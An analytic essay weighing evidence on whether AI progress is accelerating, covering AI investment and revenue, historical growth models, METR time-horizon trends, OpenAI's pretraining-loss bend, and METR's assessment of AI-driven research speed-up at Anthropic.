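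Spending has since risen. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) put American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024. That figure includes some equipment unrelated to AI.

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI investment will average 3.6 per cent of GDP between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than in the canal, railway, electrification, motorway or telecoms booms. He assumes that the United States completes 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. His railway comparison conflicts with the 6 per cent figure unless the two measure different things, such as a peak year and an average over the whole boom.

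High investment shows what investors expect, but they can be wrong about the timing. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts how American railway companies borrowed heavily to build more lines than the country yet needed. Many went bankrupt and the financial panic of 1873 followed, but the railways later proved very useful.

### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than investment, because it comes from customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It concludes that the two companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster.

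These figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue over the past twelve months. Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). Four quarters at $11.5 billion would total $46 billion, but the reported run rate at the end of July was $65 billion. Anthropic also counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share. Still, a fiftyfold rise would be extraordinary even if the latest total were a third too high.

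However, growth may have slowed during 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, but took about four months to double again. You and Bye think the surge could partly reflect coding agents passing a single threshold in late 2025. ChatGPT's launch produced a similar burst, and OpenAI's growth then slowed from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024.

AI looks more impressive when measured by adoption than by revenue, because a count of users gives someone who once asked for a recipe the same weight as a programmer who uses AI all day. The table's comparison with computers and the internet comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which found that 39 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, but only about one worker in nine used it every working day. It estimated that AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent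 of all working hours. The data are from August 2024, and the two companies' revenue has risen at least sixteenfold since, so use is now much heavier.

The earlier spread of the internet also helped people adopt AI quickly. Most new ChatGPT users already owned a computer or phone with an internet connection, while a household that wanted electricity in 1920 needed a power line and new wiring.

### AI as part of a longer digital trend

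The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, sees this dependence on earlier technology as evidence that AI is not fundamentally new. Its paper *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* argues that AI's central ideas developed over nearly a century. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, machine learning from the 1950s and the move to statistical methods from the 1990s. AI recently became useful because the internet supplied training data, and computing power and storage became cheap.

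ITIF also doubts that AI will match the effects of electricity, which made lighting, refrigeration, broadcasting and computers possible. It considers going from life offline to the mobile internet a bigger change for most people than going from Google searches to AI prompts. It concludes from this history that society can manage AI's risks as it managed those of earlier technologies, by gradually improving rules and practices.

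The history is accurate, but it doesn't show how fast AI is improving. Nuclear weapons also grew out of decades of physics, yet they produced one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' collection. A technology with old roots can improve at an unprecedented rate once its inputs become cheap enough. The argument is stronger against the claim that AI is a wholly separate kind of invention to which no earlier experience applies.

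Economic historians warn that a technology can improve long before it raises productivity. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830 (Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). Crafts estimated that steam added about 0.02 percentage points or less to yearly productivity growth before 1830, and about 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850. The industries that used steam early on were too small a part of the British economy to raise overall productivity much. If steam halves the costs of an industry that makes up 2 per cent of the economy, the whole economy saves only 1 per cent.

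Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare three earlier inventions to show how AI's effect might develop:

- **The light bulb** made work safer and easier to see, but once every workplace had one, productivity stopped rising on its account.
- **The electric dynamo** led to further inventions. Factories had driven their machines with belts from a central engine, and electric motors let owners rearrange the whole building. Gains of this kind can continue for much longer.
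- **The microscope** made research itself more productive, which can raise growth for as long as researchers keep finding uses for it.

"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" finds substantial evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo, which had uses across the economy and led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which made research more productive. The paper still predicts that generative AI's effects will take time, because businesses have historically been slow to reorganise around a new technology.

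According to Kishtainy, computing and communications technology raised productivity faster than steam had, and by more, and AI's effects may arrive sooner still. Computing's gains still took time to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains followed in the 1990s. A shorter delay for AI would fit a pattern of shrinking delays, but two or three technologies are too few to establish one.

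### Whether a break in growth would have precedents

If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye do not consider this a reasonable forecast, but it implies that either AI's growth slows within six years or AI transforms the whole economy. Two models of very long-run economic growth suggest that such a transformation has happened before.

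Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the world economy has grown at three successive steady rates. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after industrialisation. The first change made growth about 280 times faster and the second about 60 times. Another change on that scale would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

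Hanson also noticed that output grew a few hundredfold in each period before the next one began. He took this as weak evidence that another change could come within a century.

Roodman, years before his work on AI prices, described the same history with a single formula. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) he fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without its random shocks and a minor term, it is

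dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B)

where Y is output and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of s·Y^B, so if B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. The reasoning is that a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further.

Roodman estimated B at about 0.55. Each doubling of output makes growth 2^0.55, or 1.46, times faster, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68 and the one after that 47. An endless series of doublings would take only about 315 years. In the full model's median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Infinite output is physically impossible, and Roodman read the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable rather than as a forecast.

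Hanson divides the history of economic growth into distinct regimes, while Roodman models it as one accelerating curve with random disturbances. Recent data fit Roodman's curve poorly, because world growth was fastest in the 1960s and has since slowed. A common explanation is that people in richer countries began having fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people, who would have produced more ideas and raised output further. AI could restore this cycle if companies can use extra output to run more AI researchers.

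Both models also depend on ancient figures that nobody measured. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, made this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Estimates of early output are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. The US Census Bureau's summary of published estimates gives a world population of 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC and 5 to 20 million in 5000 BC. Within those ranges, population could have grown twentyfold or fallen by half. Such data cannot show whether growth was speeding up, or whether it changed in steps or continuously.

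If the ancient figures are excluded, the Industrial Revolution is the only well-documented acceleration. It shows that growth can become many times faster and stay that way, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens or when to expect it next. The acceleration also took generations, even in Britain, so it is not a precedent for such a change within a few years.

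## Whether progress has sped up since 2024

Time horizons and capability indices have both risen roughly twice as fast since 2024 as before. Pretraining loss at OpenAI, however, barely moved for almost three years and then fell steeply from early 2026. The second premise, that progress has recently sped up, is therefore well supported for the period since 2024. Whether the public evidence shows a further speed-up during 2026 depends on the measure.

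### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and machine learning, which take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script, while one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted the formula

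p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the average time taken by the people who succeeded, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

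They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's o3, the most capable model they tested, had a horizon of 110 minutes, further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). The researchers suggested progress might have been faster since 2024.

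### The doubling time gets shorter

Later estimates agreed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the series again with much longer tasks and put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

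| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

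Every estimate based mainly on recent models shows faster progress than the original. The rows cover overlapping periods and different tasks, so they are not a clean sequence. The latest figure falls between METR's two January estimates, so it is not evidence that the pace rose again during 2026.

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the change. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the later GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and regards them as an improvement overall.

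METR needed harder tasks because the best models were failing too few of the existing ones. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at METR's latest rate, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether a new model is on the trend or well ahead of it.

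### Which errors would change the trend

Large errors in the horizons need not affect the doubling time. If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would double too, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without becoming steeper. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon because an unusually easy selection of tasks likewise helps all the models.

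*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested whether uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects METR's estimated doubling time. METR treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, even when only a few had tried it, and used rough estimates where nobody had succeeded. In the January task set, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler added this uncertainty to the calculation and varied the assumptions. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

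The horizons themselves were much less reliable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting the model's own margin of error.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, which would make the times on those tasks too short compared with those on easier tasks. If it did, METR has underestimated the newest models' horizons, and progress has been faster than the slope of its trend line indicates.

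METR's formula could also have exaggerated the speed-up, because it assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are only slightly harder for models than two-minute ones. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

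Leading models passed through this easy stretch at about the time the trend appears to steepen. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of an hour. But horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the same tasks. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, so the easy stretch cannot explain all of the faster trend.

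### Judgment and everyday work

A computer could score every task in METR's original set. The November update added some tasks that require judgment, and models did poorly on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

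Models improved somewhat at designing tests. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two verbal grades cannot show whether progress is speeding up, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who developed the "normal technology" view with Narayanan, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

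Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend is misleading even for technical work. He compared the time horizons that forecasters had estimated from models' ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on internal tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

If these ratios were constant, real work would follow the same trend after a delay. For a factor of 33, or about five doublings, the delay would be about 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, based on evidence that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, the acceleration on benchmarks has only partly reached the work of OpenAI's staff. Four months is a short period, though,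 and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. All of those tasks still had automatic scoring, so they were tidier than most jobs.

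### The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models, partly to support loss-based limits on AI progress. OpenAI had tested them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It was about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric average probability that these models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent.

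Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the data with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old one.

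The ratio is large partly because the earlier fall was slow. With the usual growth in training compute, the 2020 scaling law predicts that loss falls by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4's level. OpenAI's loss fell at a third of that rate before February 2026 and has fallen at more than twice that rate since. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the average fall was about 0.06 a year, close to the prediction. The comparison is rough because the 2020 exponent came from a different kind of text, but it suggests that OpenAI's pretraining lagged and then caught up, and that the years before 2026 were at least as unusual as what followed.

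Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in Don't Worry About the Vase that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI then returned to models with a higher loss, so a chart of only the record lows would show loss falling faster before 2026 and a smaller bend in the trend.

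### Anthropic's loss and ECI scores

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's own loss and ECI trends. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so nobody can tell from the figures which has the better base model.

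Kaplan also reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores with almost no change in loss. At both companies, then, models became much more capable for a time with little sign of it in pretraining loss.

Anthropic's data help narrow down what caused the bend. A discovery that spread through the industry should have lowered loss at both companies, while a problem that OpenAI had and then fixed would show up only in OpenAI's figures. A clear bend at OpenAI and a faint one at Anthropic would fit a modest general speed-up combined with a recovery at OpenAI.

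### Capability indices bent in 2024

Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures of AI ability and found that it had on three, at about the time reasoning models appeared. In the same few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. These changes came too close together for the data to separate their effects.

The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. On this programming benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the 2024 speed-up may have been strongest where models have plenty of time, attempts and tools.

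OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024 and was still active in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) noted that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's scores rose at a roughly steady rate before and after its change. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so when its rate also doubled, it caught up and took the lead.

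On this reading, each company has doubled its pace once and the lead has passed from one to the other, so the frontier has not doubled its pace twice. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI help with research.

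Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He rejects this reading because the company's unreleased models scored higher than they would if progress had returned to its earlier rate after the jump. Outsiders cannot test the unreleased models themselves, so they have few results with which to settle the question.

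### Why loss bent in 2026 and the indices did not

METR also publishes its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Neither the MCI nor the ECI shows a bend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model can use these to reason for longer, check its work or try again. The benchmarks behind both indices leave models fairly free to do this, whereas reasoning does not lower pretraining loss.

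An index can rise steadily while the source of its growth changes. Suppose OpenAI's score grew by 15 points a year before 2026, with 13 points coming from better use of output tokens and two from lower loss. If loss then fell seven times as fast and contributed 14 points a year, while better use of tokens added only one, the score would still grow by 15 points a year.

These invented numbers also show a weakness in the explanation, which requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, and by about the right amount. This could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but METR offers the idea only as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

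Noise could also hide a small acceleration in the indices. Suppose falling loss had accounted for a tenth of the growth in OpenAI's scores. If loss then fell seven times as fast and nothing else changed, the scores would rise 60 per cent faster, which is too small a change to detect from a few models.

Researchers could test METR's idea by limiting how many tokens each model may use. If the idea is right, OpenAI's 2026 models should be much further ahead of their predecessors under a strict limit than on ordinary benchmarks.

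### Rival explanations of the bend in loss

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the delayed improvements together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model's date is close to the February break in METR's fit. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". This explanation accounts well for the long flat stretch and the weaker bend at Anthropic, but it does not explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all.

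**More compute** could also explain the bend in OpenAI's chart, alone or together with a backlog. After fixing its pretraining problems, OpenAI could have used computing power it already owned for a series of larger training runs. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually put the largest runs at three to four months, so there was time for at least one more large run. Raschka would like to see the chart with training compute in place of dates. If all 13 models lay on one smooth curve, compute would explain the bend. If the loss of the 2026 models fell below the curve, better methods or data would have to explain the rest.

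**Better data.** Raschka expects some future gains from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. OpenAI's test text is code, so training on more or better code could lower the loss there without helping as much elsewhere. Some evidence suggests the choice of text is not decisive. Ivanov measured how quickly open-weight models improve at a constant loss and got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other text, but he did not test for a bend in OpenAI's models.

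OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 5 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model has about 5 per cent more loss per token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.96, enough to cancel two years of progress at the old rate. This could make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, but it could not produce the steep fall in loss afterwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

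OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. All the models were tested on the same text, so an unusually easy sample would lower every score and leave the shape much the same. The sample would create a bend only if it suited the 2026 models in particular, for example because it resembles code that appeared only in their training data.

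These explanations make different predictions about OpenAI's next models:

| Explanation | What should happen to loss next | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the old ideas | A return to about 0.06 a year during 2027 |
| More compute | The fall stays fast only while training runs keep growing quickly | All the models lie on one curve of loss against compute |
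| Better data | Loss on code keeps falling faster than loss on other text | A weaker bend on web pages or books |
| Changed tokenizers | The recent rate continues, since the error lies in the older figures | A smaller bend when OpenAI measures loss per character |
| Small test sample | The fall looks slower on new text | A weaker bend on a larger sample |

The backlog and the larger training runs it made possible are the best-supported explanation so far. This explanation fits the timing, OpenAI's account and the near-normal average rate since GPT-3.5. But it does not rule out a lasting increase in the speed of research. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

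He expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the 2026 rate, in 12 to 16 months at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and in roughly three years at the rate before 2026. A base model with a loss of 0.70 by mid-2027 would therefore be hard to explain as the last of a backlog.

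## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The third premise is that AI systems now do enough of the research behind new models to speed up their development, a process known as research feedback. Trends in loss or benchmark scores cannot establish this, because they look the same whether the extra progress comes from AI, new staff or more computing power, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. However, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and AI agents have mostly done badly when researchers asked them to do original work.

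Much of the debate is about possible future recursive self-improvement (RSI), which usually means that AI systems build better successors with little or no human help. If each generation did this faster than the last, this could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI goes far beyond human ability within a year or less. AI can speed up research without either happening.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

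The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay for the work but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

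METR relied on Anthropic's records of its unreleased models and did not ask to try the models themselves. The records included the date each model became available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so these dates gave METR a more complete timeline than outsiders have.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

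| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. But the 95% interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. Changing the assumption about difficulty produces the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public scores alone therefore can't rule out a speed-up of only 10 per cent.

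METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Newer models are also nearing full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which adds to the uncertainty.

The result also depends on how an analyst treats Claude Mythos, a larger type of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a separate trend afterwards. This version also fitted the data well, with scores rising 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast after the jump as before. dprkay suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

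A second internal figure supports METR's main estimate. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

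### What Anthropic redacted

METR based its judgment on more than benchmarks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

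Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

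Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the finding came from evaluators reading their own expectations into ambiguous data. But it doesn't make up for the missing evidence, much of which, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

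### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

The 80 per cent figure is a subjective estimate, and the weakest of METR's main numbers. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

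For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life". The assessment is therefore limited evidence about recursive self-improvement, since a company could double its pace with better AI assistants and still depend on people to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

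### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Her calculation starts from effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, its growth is the sum of two contributions, one from training compute and one from better software, meaning algorithms and data. Suppose that software used to supply a share s of progress and growth in training compute supplied the rest, 1 − s. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, software must now supply

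2 − (1 − s) = 1 + s

and so must advance (1 + s)/s times as fast. If software supplied half of progress, it has to advance three times as fast. If it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

speed of software progress = constant × √labour × √experiment compute

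This is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs several inputs. If experiment compute grows only as it would have anyway, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labour. The same method gives these results for other estimates in METR's range, if AI help explains the whole speed-up:

| Overall pace | Labour needed if software supplied half of progress | Labour needed if it supplied two-thirds |
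|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 1.4× | 3.2× | 2.6× |
| 1.9× | 7.8× | 5.5× |
| 2× | 9× | 6.3× |
| 2.9× | 23× | 15× |

Cotra estimates four to nine times for when progress first doubled. She thinks the present figure must be higher, perhaps ten, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Faster software progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster just to hold the new pace.

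"Ten times the labour" here means that everyone works ten times as fast, not that Anthropic has ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". It defines a fourfold acceleration as one where a company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and employees who could fit four hours of work into every hour. Hiring more people is a poor substitute, since ten people rarely solve a problem in a tenth of the time.

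Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR called the polls very loose evidence. Other estimates from 2026 are far lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. In its article, Redwood Research considered even a fourfold acceleration very unlikely. Either AI's usefulness rose extremely quickly during the year, or something other than AI explains more of Anthropic's progress than Cotra assumes.

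The square in her formula is also uncertain. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result and compute for one-third, tripling software progress would take 5.2 times the labour. If the shares were reversed, it would take 27 times the labour, an increase so hard to believe that it would count as evidence against the claim that AI labour had doubled progress.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra argues that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. He breaks the feedback into three stages:

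1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

Davidson asks whether this loop could accelerate with computing power held fixed. Otherwise, faster progress might come from buying more chips, which takes money, factories and electricity. Without more chips, the loop accelerates only if each improvement in AI raises research effort by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.

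Suppose that every doubling of software efficiency makes the next doubling twice as hard, and that labour and compute matter equally, as in Cotra's formula. The outcome then depends on how much extra labour each doubling provides:

| Labour after one doubling of software | Total research effort | Time needed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.4 times as long |
| 4× | 2× | The same |
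| 8× | 2.8× | 0.7 times as long |

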